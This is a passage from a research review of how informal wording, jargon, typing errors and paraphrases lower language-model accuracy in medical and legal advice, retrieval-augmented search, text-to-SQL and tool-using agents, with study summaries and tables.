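| *The Medium is the Message* | Colorful tone | Recommendation | 5 to 13 points more changes | No |
| *The MedPerturb Dataset* | Uncertain or colorful tone | Recommendation | Answers less predictable than students' | Yes, 36 medical students |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Colorful tone | Recommendation, scored against physicians' | 10.1-point drop for GPT-4o | Yes, ten physicians |

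The amount of rewriting partly explains the range of results. Replacing a few terms leaves the order, length and most of the wording of a question unchanged, and it reduced performance only slightly. The whole accounts were two to three times as long as the clinical versions and contained material that a model had to separate from the symptoms. Everyday vocabulary is therefore probably a smaller problem than the surrounding narrative.

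Missing facts can lower accuracy. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was reliable with a complete patient history and test results but did worse when past medical history was missing. GPT-4o was more stable. But missing facts probably explain little of the 9.6-point drop that Singh and colleagues measured, because most of the drop remained when the full original text was present. Added material is a more likely cause, both in that study and in the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark.

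In the studies of tone, it is harder to tell whether the rewording preserved the facts. The physicians' unchanged advice in *Sense and Sensitivity* is useful but indirect evidence that it did, because two versions can differ in important details and still both justify a visit to a clinic. Excluding cases whose facts changed might reduce the measured effect further, but there would have to be a great many such cases to explain the 13- and 14-point drops.

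The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Unlike a diagnosis on a multiple-choice test, which has one correct answer, advice about a mild symptom may be close to the line between "wait" and "see a doctor", so a small change in the model's judgment can reverse it.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The best-supported estimate is that small and medium-sized open-weight models lose around 7 to 10 points when a patient tells a long personal story, and perhaps 1 or 2 when the patient only uses everyday terms. Current leading models may lose less, but that needs testing with accounts that patients wrote themselves and with doctors answering the same questions.

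### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves in court have a similar problem, but researchers have argued this more than they have measured it. In the United States, about three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. Lou and Shin argue that improvements on tidy legal questions may mainly help lawyers, who know how to write them. If models improve less on disorganised accounts, the gap between people with and without lawyers could grow. Lou and Shin also cite research in which training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer when information was missing.

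The argument is plausible, but the gap won't necessarily grow. Stronger models often cope better with noisy wording, as GPT-5.2 did with typing errors in maths problems, so progress could help both groups. In their own small experiment, Lou and Shin tested three models on a sample of multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. Scores fell under both kinds of damage they tested, but altered exam questions are very different from a real client's story.

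*LexPilot* (2026) measured what people leave out when they describe a legal case. Sixteen students read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, compared with 68.1% for students without legal training, whose descriptions were almost as long. Each group had only eight people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that a fair test of legal advice should include missing facts as well as informal wording, and score a model on whether it asks for those facts.

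## Jargon, abbreviations and rare terms

Jargon can make a question clearer, which typing errors almost never do. A specialist term often replaces a vague phrase with an exact one, so a query with more jargon may be easier to answer. Problems arise when the writer misuses a term or the model hasn't learned it. In each invented example below, the writer has chronic (long-term) kidney disease.

| Query | Effect of the wording |
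|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with my kidney problem? | No jargon, but "kidney problem" could mean several conditions |
| Can I take ibuprofen with CKD? | "CKD" is the standard abbreviation for chronic kidney disease, so the question is more precise |
| Can I take ibuprofen with renal colic? | The writer has misused the term. Renal colic is pain from a kidney stone, which doctors often treat with drugs like ibuprofen |
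| Can I take ibuprofen if I'm on Pathway B? | "Pathway B" is one hospital's name for its kidney programme, so an outside model can't know what it means |

People with chronic kidney disease should usually avoid ibuprofen, so the misused term could lead to a harmful answer even if the model understands every word. A severity scale that counted only specialist terms would rate the last three queries the same.

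### In-house terms

*X-SYNTH* (2026) describes a system that gives models a record of an employee's past work. In one example, a salesperson received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". Without the record, Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the customer account and the email thread correctly but flagged both abbreviations as unknown. It then concluded that there was no new business opportunity to file. Using 47 of the salesperson's earlier interactions, the system identified "FZ" as "Formal Zone", the company's term for filing a new business opportunity. The sender was therefore asking for the filing that the model had judged unnecessary.

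This is one example, chosen to show the system's benefits, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It resembles the results with invented drug slang in the previous section, where models usually treated an unfamiliar word as irrelevant. More training on public text would not help with "FZ", because its meaning exists only inside the company. "PO", by contrast, has too many public meanings, including "purchase order" in business and "by mouth" in medicine.

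### Whether models know specialist and rare words

Models have usually seen standard specialist terms in training but may not know them well. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used terms from patients' medical records to test two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the general-purpose one and UltraMedical, which had extra training on medical text.

In the definition task, the model chose the meaning of a term in a medical note from five options. The wrong options were definitions of other terms with similar meanings. In the recognition task, the model decided whether a word in a note was jargon, meaning that a layperson probably wouldn't understand it.

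| Task | Questions | Guessing | General model | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

Medical training did not help on either task. The confidence intervals for the definition scores overlap, so those scores aren't good evidence that it did harm. In recognizing jargon, UltraMedical was worse than the general model by a statistically significant margin. Among the words on which the two models disagreed, UltraMedical was wrong about 368 and the general model about 197. All but one of UltraMedical's 368 mistakes came from calling an ordinary word jargon. Its false alarms included "tablet" and "addiction".

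However, the answer key for the recognition task is doubtful. All the words came from a collection of terms that experts had marked as hard for people with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabelled a word as ordinary if software rated its medical meaning as close to a non-medical dictionary definition. A model marked wrong for calling such a word jargon may therefore match the experts' label. This could explain why both models scored close to guessing.

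UltraMedical's most confident answers were also right less often than its confidence implied. Keng and Sun traced many of its false alarms to a few parts of the network that bias it towards answering "jargon". Reducing the influence of those parts raised its recognition score to 56.1%.

One pair of small models isn't enough to show whether specialist training helps in general. The result may be due to UltraMedical's particular training data, and the researchers' attempt to train a better-controlled version did not produce a reliable model. Knowing terms is also a separate skill from giving stable advice when the wording changes. The medical model MedGemma did well at the second skill in the previous section.

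Knowing a word also means knowing how to use it in a sentence. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested this with rare words such as "songster" and "gasman", most of which are not jargon. They generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one each model gave a higher probability. The pairs covered 67 grammatical patterns at three levels of word rarity. The common words occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and the rarest occur about once in every 6 to 60 million.

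The scores of seven models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the most common words and the rarest. The losses were much larger when the answer depended on knowing one particular word. For example, "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical, but replacing "lugged" with "lolled" makes it ungrammatical, because people can lug something but can't loll it. Scores on this pattern fell by 14 to 15 points, depending on how the researchers questioned the models.

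Rare words caused trouble for people too. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, covering 12 patterns. On patterns where the models had declined, their choices were correct 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of pairs they couldn't decide on also rose, from 15.6% to 32.5%. On patterns where the models had been stable, they were correct about 98% of the time, however rare the words were.

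On the patterns in this sample where the models' scores declined, they fell by 6.7 points. When White and Arase kept only the pairs where at least two of the three people had chosen the intended sentence, the fall was 4.2 points. Some of the decline therefore comes from sentences that are unclear to people too. The models were judging grammar, not answering questions, but these results, like those for slang, suggest that an unfamiliar word does the most harm when the answer depends on it.

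### Making a question more or less technical

*Prompt Engineering* (Schreiter, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, tested how models answer when words in a question are replaced with more general or more specific ones, which is close to changing how technical the question is. The questions covered science, maths, medicine and law, and came from MMLU, GSM8K and the PhD-level science set GPQA. The four models, which included Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2, are now old.

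Schreiter replaced a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable nouns in a question with words of low, intermediate or high specificity, giving nine variants, and then did the same for verbs. There were too few suitable adjectives to test. The specificity score uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific:

specificity = *d* − log((1 + *n*) ÷ *N*) − log(*l*)

Here *d* is the word's depth in the tree, *n* is the number of narrower terms below it, *N* is the total number of entries in the tree and *l* is the number of meanings the word has. "Poodle" is more specific than "dog" because it is deeper in the tree and has fewer narrower terms. The thesis has a plus sign before the first logarithm, but its average scores, about 21 for nouns and 12 for verbs, fit a minus sign.

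Schreiter concluded that models do best within a certain range of specificity, roughly 18 to 20 for nouns and 8 to 11 for verbs. This range is probably an artefact of the method, which looked for the specificity score with the most correct answers rather than the highest share of correct answers, so the peak will tend to fall wherever there are most questions. The peak also shifted with the specificity of the questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the "best" noun score was 17.8 when every replaceable noun was made more general and 22.6 when every one was made more specific.

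The thesis also calculated the correlation between specificity and accuracy for 24 combinations of model, benchmark and word type. Five correlations were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance, and all five were negative. Only one of them involved nouns, while three involved verbs in the GSM8K maths problems, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.89. More specific nouns therefore had little consistent effect, but more specific verbs were associated with worse mathematical reasoning.

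Word replacements that changed the meaning of the questions could explain much of the verb result. Before picking a replacement, a language model chose which meaning of the original word was intended, and it was right 79% of the time in a small check. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 49% chance of getting all three meanings right in a question with three replaced words. Even with the right meaning, the replacement could be a broader or narrower term instead of a synonym.

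In a legal question about a breeder who lies about a puppy's pedigree, replacing a noun changed "the representation was false" to "the psychosexuality was false". The new word came from the low-specificity set, which also caused the largest fall in accuracy from replacing nouns (15.4%, for Mistral Large 2). Replacing many words seems to have done more harm than making them more specific, so the thesis is weak evidence about jargon.

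In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) made technical questions plainer instead. They tested GPT-4o on 33 text questions about undergraduate thermodynamics and had a model worsen each one in three separate ways, at two levels. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| What they worsened | Original | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
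| Spelling and punctuation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Technical terms | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o's score rises by 0.03 as clarity goes from moderately to severely worse, but this could easily be chance. The rise equals one question out of 33, and each average has a standard error of about 0.015 from randomness in the answers. The same applies to the fall from 0.52 to 0.49 for technical terms. The larger falls for clarity and spelling, equal to about four questions each, are too big to be random variation between runs, though a different set of 33 questions could give quite different results.

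The changes to technical terms removed jargon. In one question, "Which process of an ideal gas" became "What kind of gas step", and the total change in free energy became "the energy change overall". The small effect is consistent with the 1.4-point drop from everyday medical terms reported in the previous section.

The researchers meant this rewrite to preserve the physics, but it drops the word "ideal" and describes the total energy of a gas and its surroundings as falling, which is impossible. The clarity edits to the same question also drop "ideal", so lost content may explain some of the fall from 0.52 to 0.40. The test is therefore better evidence that missing details matter than that GPT-4o can do without technical terms.

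### Precise questions and damaged terms

A much larger study also found that vagueness matters more than technical vocabulary. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, collected 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and had GPT-4o label each one for features such as rare words, specialised subject matter and missing detail. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. The researchers rated a question safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong.

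The table shows how three of the features were related to risk. The odds ratio compares the odds of a worse rating with and without the feature, adjusting for the other features. The last column gives two estimates of the difference in the chance of a risky rating between otherwise similar questions with and without the feature.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Difference in chance of a risky rating |
|---|---|---|
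| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 20 to 21 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 1 to 2 points |
| Specialised subject | 1.00 | less than 1 point |

Vague questions were far more likely to get wrong answers, while rare words made little difference. "Tell me about Tesla", for example, is vague because it could refer to the company, its cars or its shares.

Watson and colleagues compared questions with a supplied passage, multiple-choice questions and open questions that the model answers from memory. Specialised questions were more common among the risky ones for some of these types and less common for others, a difference that the overall average does not show. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on how familiar the model is with the subject.

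These results are correlations across different questions, not comparisons of the same question with and without jargon, so questions with rare words may just cover harder subjects. The "specialised" label is also too broad to isolate jargon, since it applied to about 81% of the questions. GPT-4o answered paraphrases, which may have dropped some of the rare words, and that could make their effect look smaller than it is.

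If an answer depends on a specialist term, damage to that term should affect the answer more than damage to other words. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) found some support for this. The study added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease") or deleted words, at three levels. It tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model, on tasks such as classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes.

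At the lightest level of damage, scores tended to be lower when more of the damaged words were medical terms. Higher levels showed no clear difference, probably because the rest of the text was also badly damaged. The study did not test damage to medical terms separately from damage to other words, so other differences between the texts could have contributed.

Light noise sometimes raised scores. Joshi reports that scores improved in 38 of 270 cases, and either improved or fell by less than 5% in 151. But these totals count several measures of the same answers, such as accuracy and precision, as separate cases. In the study's breakdown by type of noise, which counts each condition once, scores improved in only 5 of 72 conditions and were stable or better in 40. Deleting words never improved a score, and it caused all four drops of more than 50%.

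One improvement involved an abstract about gallbladder cancer. The stored answer was "digestive system disease", but the model originally chose "neoplasm" (a tumour). When noise damaged words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", it switched to the stored answer. Both answers are reasonable, since gallbladder cancer is a tumour and a disease of the digestive system. The model switched because the noise had hidden a term that supported "neoplasm", not because it understood the text any better.

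### What a graded jargon test would need

Very few studies increase jargon in graded steps. Schreiter varied specificity, but most of the replacements were not jargon. Geißler and colleagues removed technical terms, and White and Arase graded the rarity of words in isolated sentences. None of these studies provides a degradation curve for specialist terms in users' questions, so we don't know whether a second or third term typically raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

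A better test would start with plain queries and have specialists write variants with one, two and three correct terms. Every version would need to contain the same facts. "CKD" is a fair replacement for "chronic kidney disease" but not for "my kidney problem", because there the abbreviation adds information that makes the question easier to answer.

A count of terms ignores how rare each one is. Word frequency, which White and Arase used, could provide a second scale with a real unit. It would work less well for abbreviations, since the letters "PO" may be common while the intended meaning is rare. For abbreviations, researchers could also record how many meanings each one has in the relevant field.

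Misused terms and in-house terms need separate curves because they call for different responses. If someone with chronic kidney disease mistakenly writes "renal colic", a good model might ask about the term because it conflicts with the rest of the message. For in-house terms, researchers could invent names that no model has seen and vary how much explanation the query gives, from none to a full definition. If the query gives no explanation, asking what the term means should count as a success.

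Two controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Plain replacements:** Replacing the same number of words with other plain words would show how much of a decline comes from rewriting itself. In Schreiter's test, this might have accounted for most of it.
- **Definitions:** Asking the model to define each term separately, as Keng and Sun did, would help distinguish a missing term from a failure to use a known one.

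Specialists and laypeople should also answer the variants. If specialists find the jargon version harder than the plain one, the rewriting has probably damaged the question. To detect a drop of a few points, the test would need far more questions than the 33 in the thermodynamics study.

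## Queries that pass through search, databases and tools

Most of the tests so far gave a query straight to a model and scored the reply. Many products add steps before the answer, such as a document search, a database request or a series of tool calls by an agent. Noisy wording can make the search fetch the wrong document, the request name the wrong column, or the agent call the wrong tool. The answer can then be wrong even if the model itself would have handled the wording correctly.

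### One informal query, step by step

Suppose someone types "hey is ibuprofen ok w my water tablets" into a health service that uses retrieval-augmented generation. One of its leaflets explains that ibuprofen can make diuretics less effective and strain the kidneys. In this invented example, the query can fail at five points:

1. Some systems search only when the model seems unsure. The question looks simple, so the model may skip the search and answer from memory.
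2. A keyword search looks for shared words, but the leaflet says "diuretics". A dense retriever compares embeddings instead, so it can match different words. It may still confuse the query with a page about tablets that purify drinking water.
3. The search may find the right leaflet but rank it twelfth. If the system passes on only the top five results, the model never sees it.
4. The model has to notice that the passages it received are about the wrong kind of tablet.
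5. The model has to work out what "water tablets" means when it writes the answer, even if the search went well.

### What happens to the search results

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) measured these losses for four aspects of wording: formality, readability, politeness and grammar. Two of their four question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, contain tidy questions about named people and things. The other two, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, contain real searches from Bing and Google.

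For each aspect, the researchers took 5,000 questions from each set. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them to be less formal, less readable or more polite, using three prompts for each. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne?" plus a remark about being curious. For grammar, software either added typing errors, with a 20% chance for each word, or translated the question into Afrikaans and back.

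Two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, searched for passages. Nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, then answered using the top five passages. Newer models have since replaced these families.

The table shows the average relative drop across the four question sets. Recall is the share of queries for which the top five passages contain the answer. Answer match is the share of replies that contain the stored answer. The results in the last two columns come from searches with ModernBERT, and the LLM judge graded only Qwen2.5-72B's replies.

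| Change to the query | Recall, Contriever | Recall, ModernBERT | Answer match, nine models | LLM judge, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less formal | 21.6% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Less readable | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| More polite | 6.9% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Typing errors | 22.2% | 14.8% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| Translated and back | 19.0% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The abstract's figures are much larger because they are maxima. The largest fall in recall, 40.41%, came from less formal queries on MS MARCO with Contriever, where recall was already low and fell from about 25% to 15%. Contriever's recall fell by 20% or less on each of the other three datasets, and ModernBERT's fell by 15.5% on MS MARCO. The abstract also reports a fall of up to 38.86% in answer match for ungrammatical queries, although the largest fall in the results tables is 35.3%, for Llama-3.1-70B on PopQA.

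Those ungrammatical queries were questions translated into Afrikaans and back, which can damage more than grammar. In one example, the ship "HMS Blankney" became "HMS Blankey". A search for a ship depends heavily on its name, but the researchers' rule for checking meaning allowed up to two changed characters in a name. They found that 95% to 97% of the translated questions they checked had kept their meaning, but they checked none from PopQA, where translation did the most harm. The 27.6% average is therefore weak evidence of how grammatical errors by people writing in a second language affect results.

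How much informal wording lowers scores also depends on how the answers are scored. On MS MARCO, less formal queries lowered Qwen2.5-72B's answer match by 20.7%, but its score from an LLM judge fell by only 4.1%. An LLM judge can accept a correct answer in different words, so much of the 20.7% probably reflects changes in how the answers were phrased. The average 41% fall in exact match is even less informative, because a correct answer with one extra word fails.

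Informal rewrites were also about 14 tokens longer than the originals. Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the losses, since the translated queries were slightly shorter and did worse. That shows length isn't the only cause, but the friendly padding could still explain much of the loss from informality. Real searches are often both short and casual, so these results may not apply to them.

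### How much of the loss comes from searching

On PopQA, rewording lowered scores by an average of 22.5% when the models used search and 10.8% when they answered from memory. Less formal wording made almost no difference without search. This suggests that the models could interpret the informal questions and that most of the decline occurred during passage retrieval.

Search can still help users with messy queries, even though the relative drop is larger with search. Suppose search raises a model's score on clean queries from 30% to 55%. With the drops above, messy queries would score about 43% with search and 27% without it.

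Comparing the two systems also can't show exactly where each error began. A more direct test would search with the clean query but give the model the noisy one, then do the reverse. If scores fall only when the search uses the noisy query, the drop comes from retrieval.

Many of the missing passages were still in the results, but ranked lower. With typing errors, Contriever's recall fell by 22.2% for the top five passages and by 12.0% for the top 100. ModernBERT's recall fell by 14.8% and 6.2%, respectively. Giving the language model more passages would therefore recover some of the lost information, but the model would have to find it among many irrelevant passages.

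### Misspellings and synonyms in newer retrievers

Contriever and ModernBERT are small encoder models. Many newer retrievers are built from large language models instead, and Li and colleagues tested whether these handle altered queries better. They misspelled queries, reordered their words, substituted synonyms, paraphrased them and made them more like keyword searches.

The newer retrievers handled misspellings better than the encoder models did, but synonyms remained a problem for every model family. The effect of paraphrasing depended more on the collection and perhaps on query length. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more stable.

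Misspellings and synonyms probably cause different problems. A retriever trained on plenty of messy text can match "diuretc" to "diuretic" because the misspelling has only one likely reading. "Water tablets" is spelled correctly but has more than one plausible meaning. As retrievers improve, everyday names for technical things may therefore become a bigger obstacle than misspellings.

Li and colleagues also found that the clearest predictor of stability was how evenly a model spreads its embeddings across different directions. But when they trained a model to spread its embeddings more evenly, it did not become consistently more robust. The property may help identify fragile retrievers without causing their fragility.

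### Deciding when to search

Adaptive systems also decide whether to search, and do so only when they seem to need outside information. Jang and colleagues tested two such systems. DRAGIN monitors signals such as the probabilities of the model's next words and searches when the model seems uncertain. Search-o1 lets the model write its own search queries as it reasons.

The table shows accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. These systems used Contriever for the search.

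| System | Original | Spelling errors | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN | 37.6% | 23.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Search-o1 | 20.2% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ-32B with DRAGIN | 26.6% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| QwQ-32B with Search-o1 | 59.2% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

QwQ-32B with Search-o1 was by far the most accurate system, but spelling errors still lowered its accuracy by 13 points. With keyword search instead of Contriever, the errors lowered it from 63.4% to 50.6%. The errors were heavy, damaging five of the question's twelve words in the published example, so the scores are a poor guide to accuracy with ordinary typing.

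The results for the human rewrites are more worrying because the rewrites look more like real queries, and three of the four systems did worse on them than on the misspelled questions. But people rewrote only 100 questions from each dataset, while the main tests used 500, so the two sets of results may not cover the same questions. The rewriters may also have left out details needed for the search.

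For up to 55% of questions, human rewrites changed a 32-billion-parameter model's decision about whether to search. This figure counts a question if either of its two rewrites changed the decision, so it overstates the effect of rewording a question once. If the two rewrites had independent effects, each would have about a one in three chance of changing the decision, which is still a lot.

Wrong decisions about whether to search explain only part of the lost accuracy. With spelling errors, the systems skipped a needed search in at most 9.4% of cases. QwQ-32B got about half of the misspelled 2WikiMultiHopQA questions wrong, so most of its failures must have another cause, such as a poor search or a mistake in combining the facts.

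Rewording also affects how many searches a model runs. For QwQ-32B with Search-o1, the number of searches per question on the same dataset changed by an average of 79% with spelling errors, but it changed by 83% when the question became a clear command ("Name the child of the director"). The number of searches therefore seems to be unstable in general, and some of the change may be due to chance.

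### Questions to a database

A text-to-SQL system translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and must match the user's words to the names of tables and columns. Suppose a shop manager asks "how many punters did we pick up last year", and the customer table has one column for the date an account was created and another for the date of the first order. Either column gives a plausible number, so the manager gets no warning if the system picks the wrong one.

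Researchers usually measure execution accuracy, which counts a generated database query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) generated paraphrases of questions from the correct SQL to preserve their meaning. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions contained no deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes, so a change of wording alone can substantially reduce accuracy, though these models are now old.

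Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness*, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. They compared single-step systems, which choose the relevant tables and columns and write the SQL once, with agents that can explore the database, run queries and revise them.

| | Single-step | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 from Spider 1 | 135 from the harder Spider 2.0 |
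| Can it see the result and try again? | No | Yes |
| Most harmful changes | Neighbouring-key errors, translation into Chinese, translation into Chinese and back | Translation into Chinese, translation into Chinese and back, wrong word forms |

Random capital letters and misplaced spaces did little harm to the agents, but wrong word forms, as in "the two most commoner causes of traffic accident", did more. Tu and colleagues conclude that changes in vocabulary and grammar harm agents more than surface noise such as typing errors does, and that the reverse is true for single-step systems.

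The comparison between single-step systems and agents is uncertain, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents had different and much harder questions. Spider 1 is too easy to test agents well, and Spider 2.0 is too hard for most single-step systems. Comparisons within the agentic setting are safer, since every change was applied to the same 135 questions. Altering only one sentence of each query also did less harm than altering every sentence, as we would expect if the rewording caused the losses.

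Some of the changes altered more than the style, though. Putting a question about past accidents into the future tense can change its meaning, and putting a question into Chinese changes the language rather than adding noise to the English. The results for wrong word forms are the most relevant to grammatical errors, but a wrong form can also damage a comparison, as when "other years" becomes "other year".

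One plausible reason the agents tolerate typing errors is that a misspelled column name in the SQL makes the database return an error, and the agent can then look up the right name. If a rewording instead leads the agent to an existing but wrong column, the query runs normally and no error alerts the agent.

Simpler systems use fixed rules to turn questions into structured requests. *GLARE* (2026), which describes an interface for asking how another model makes its decisions, compared such rules with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B. With misspelled questions, the model produced the expected request 79.6% of the time and the rules 48.7%. The model's performance did not fall when synonyms replaced words in the questions. However, it was fine-tuned for a narrow set of requests, and producing those is much easier than finding the right column in an unfamiliar database.

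### Unclear requests to agents

Agents that book, buy or change things for a user must work out the user's goal and then choose a series of tools. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of noisy user instructions separately from the effect of bad tool results.

Here, "user noise" means requests that are ambiguous, contradict themselves, include irrelevant information, drift off topic or probe the agent's limits. It doesn't include slang, bad grammar or typing errors. The researchers tuned the noise to lower a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable, so it is closer to an attack than to a sample of ordinary requests.

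They added the noise to two existing benchmarks in which agents talk to a simulated user and call tools. The averages below cover 25 models or model settings, because they tested some models both with and without extended reasoning.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Average | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| VitaBench | Average | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
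| | GPT-5.2 | 53% | 45% | 45% |

User noise lowered the average success rate by 7 to 8 points on both benchmarks, a relative drop of 11% on τ²-Bench and 19% on VitaBench. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 20.8%, also includes tool noise, so it does not measure the effect of unclear requests alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to noise in user instructions. The difference is large on τ²-Bench but less than two points on VitaBench. They suggest that an agent can often use common sense to interpret an unclear instruction, but can't guess what a missing tool result contained.

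Among the types of user noise, contradictory instructions lowered performance the most, while ambiguous ones had only a limited effect. Informal wording is more likely to make a request vague than contradictory, so it probably lowers performance by less than 7 or 8 points on these tasks, although nobody tested this directly.

Newer agents still do worse when given bad information. *AgentPerturb* (2026) removed information, added irrelevant details or introduced mistakes in four parts of a task, including the user's request. In two sets of results, success rates fell by 5.7% and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 15.8% and 11.6% for Claude Opus 5. These averages combine all four parts, so they don't show how much of the decline came from changes to the request.

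### Changed words and changed layout

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested whether agents react more to changes in wording or in presentation. It compared paraphrases and synonyms with changes in sentence order, changes in layout and added irrelevant sentences. The study covered ten models, three benchmarks (two of maths problems and one of questions that require several documents) and about 11,150 variants. Each of its 68 cells is a combination of model, benchmark and method of working, and some combinations were repeated using different software to write the variants.

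The researchers measured the flip rate, or how often the agents' final answers changed, and matched the two groups of changes by how much text had changed. The flip rate was on average 19.7 percentage points higher for paraphrases and synonyms than for changes of presentation, and it was higher in 64 of the 68 cells.

The gap varied widely around that average, depending on the model. It was 11.1 points in the 48 cells without a Qwen model, which implies an average of about 40 points in the 20 cells with one. The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the original analysis. Its gap was only 1.1 points on the tasks where they expected a clear effect and 0.4 on the others. With about 200 runs per cell, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

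Lost content may explain part of the gap. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and Qwen2.5-7B checked that they still had the same answer. Simple rules made the presentation changes and kept every number and question word, so these changes were less likely to damage the question. When a different model repeated some of the checks, it agreed only moderately with Qwen2.5-7B (0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Based on that model's decisions, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 cells.

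*AgentDiff* therefore supports the claim that results vary by model more strongly than the claim that changing words is 20 points worse than changing layout. It also recorded each step of Qwen2.5-14B's work, which helps show how an agent goes off course. Rewording usually left the first action the same, but from the second step on, it changed the agent's written reasoning more than presentation changes did, a difference that checking only the first action would miss.

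### When extra steps add errors and when they fix them

Small losses compound over multiple steps if nothing catches the errors. Suppose a task has three independent steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time with a clean query and 90% with a noisy one. The whole task then succeeds 86% of the time with the clean query (0.95³) and 73% with the noisy one (0.90³), so a 5-point drop at each step becomes a 13-point drop overall. If the system fixes half of the failures at each step, the overall success rates rise to 93% and 86%, and the drop shrinks to 7 points.

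A system can't fix an error without some sign that it has made one. Databases often provide this sign by rejecting invalid requests. But a search engine usually returns five passages even when they match the query poorly, so the model has to judge whether they are relevant.

A reranker adds such a check by comparing each retrieved passage with the query more carefully and reordering the results. In PopQA tests by Cao and colleagues, reranking raised recall by 16.6% for reworded queries and 7.4% for the originals, and answer match by 8.5% and 1.8%. The larger gains for reworded queries fit the earlier finding that many of the right passages were present but ranked too low.

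A system can also rephrase the query before searching. With a method called HyDE, a model writes an imaginary passage that would answer the question, and the retriever looks for real passages like it. For the ibuprofen query, the imaginary passage would probably contain the word "diuretics", which the user didn't type.

With HyDE, ModernBERT's recall rose by an average of only 2.6% for queries that were less formal, less readable, more polite or misspelled. It fell by 5.4% for the original queries and by 11% for queries translated into Afrikaans and back. If translation has changed a name, the imaginary passage may describe the wrong person or ship and lead the search further from the right document. Rephrasing helps when the model interprets the query more accurately than the retriever does, but it can't restore information lost from the query.

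According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of database systems, some of the loss from paraphrasing disappears if a system gets several attempts and only one has to be right. In practice, though, the user wouldn't know which attempt was right.

Wang and colleagues found that unclear instructions made agents most uncertain at the first step, while bad tool results caused uncertainty from the middle of the task onwards. At the first step, an agent can still ask what the user meant before acting on a wrong guess. Agents may rarely recover later. In the *AgentDiff* runs, Qwen2.5-14B corrected itself only about 2% of the time, whether the change was to the words or the presentation. Those tasks gave it few outside signs of an error, so an agent that gets error messages from a database may recover more often.

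## Which models decline most steeply

Noisy wording usually lowers larger models' scores a little less than those of smaller models from the same family. Models mostly rank the same on noisy questions as on clean ones, except where their clean scores were close. Medical training, instruction tuning and reasoning have helped some models and not others.

### Typing errors and paraphrases in Brittlebench

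Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to show how much a benchmark score depends on the exact form of the question. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, in 15 ways that fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typing errors, missing function words and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or a fuller restatement of the question. Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

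The table shows absolute drops in points, averaged over the six benchmarks. The paraphrase column averages three kinds of paraphrase, and a negative number means the score rose.

| Model | Clean score | Typing errors | Paraphrases | Quotation marks around the prompt |
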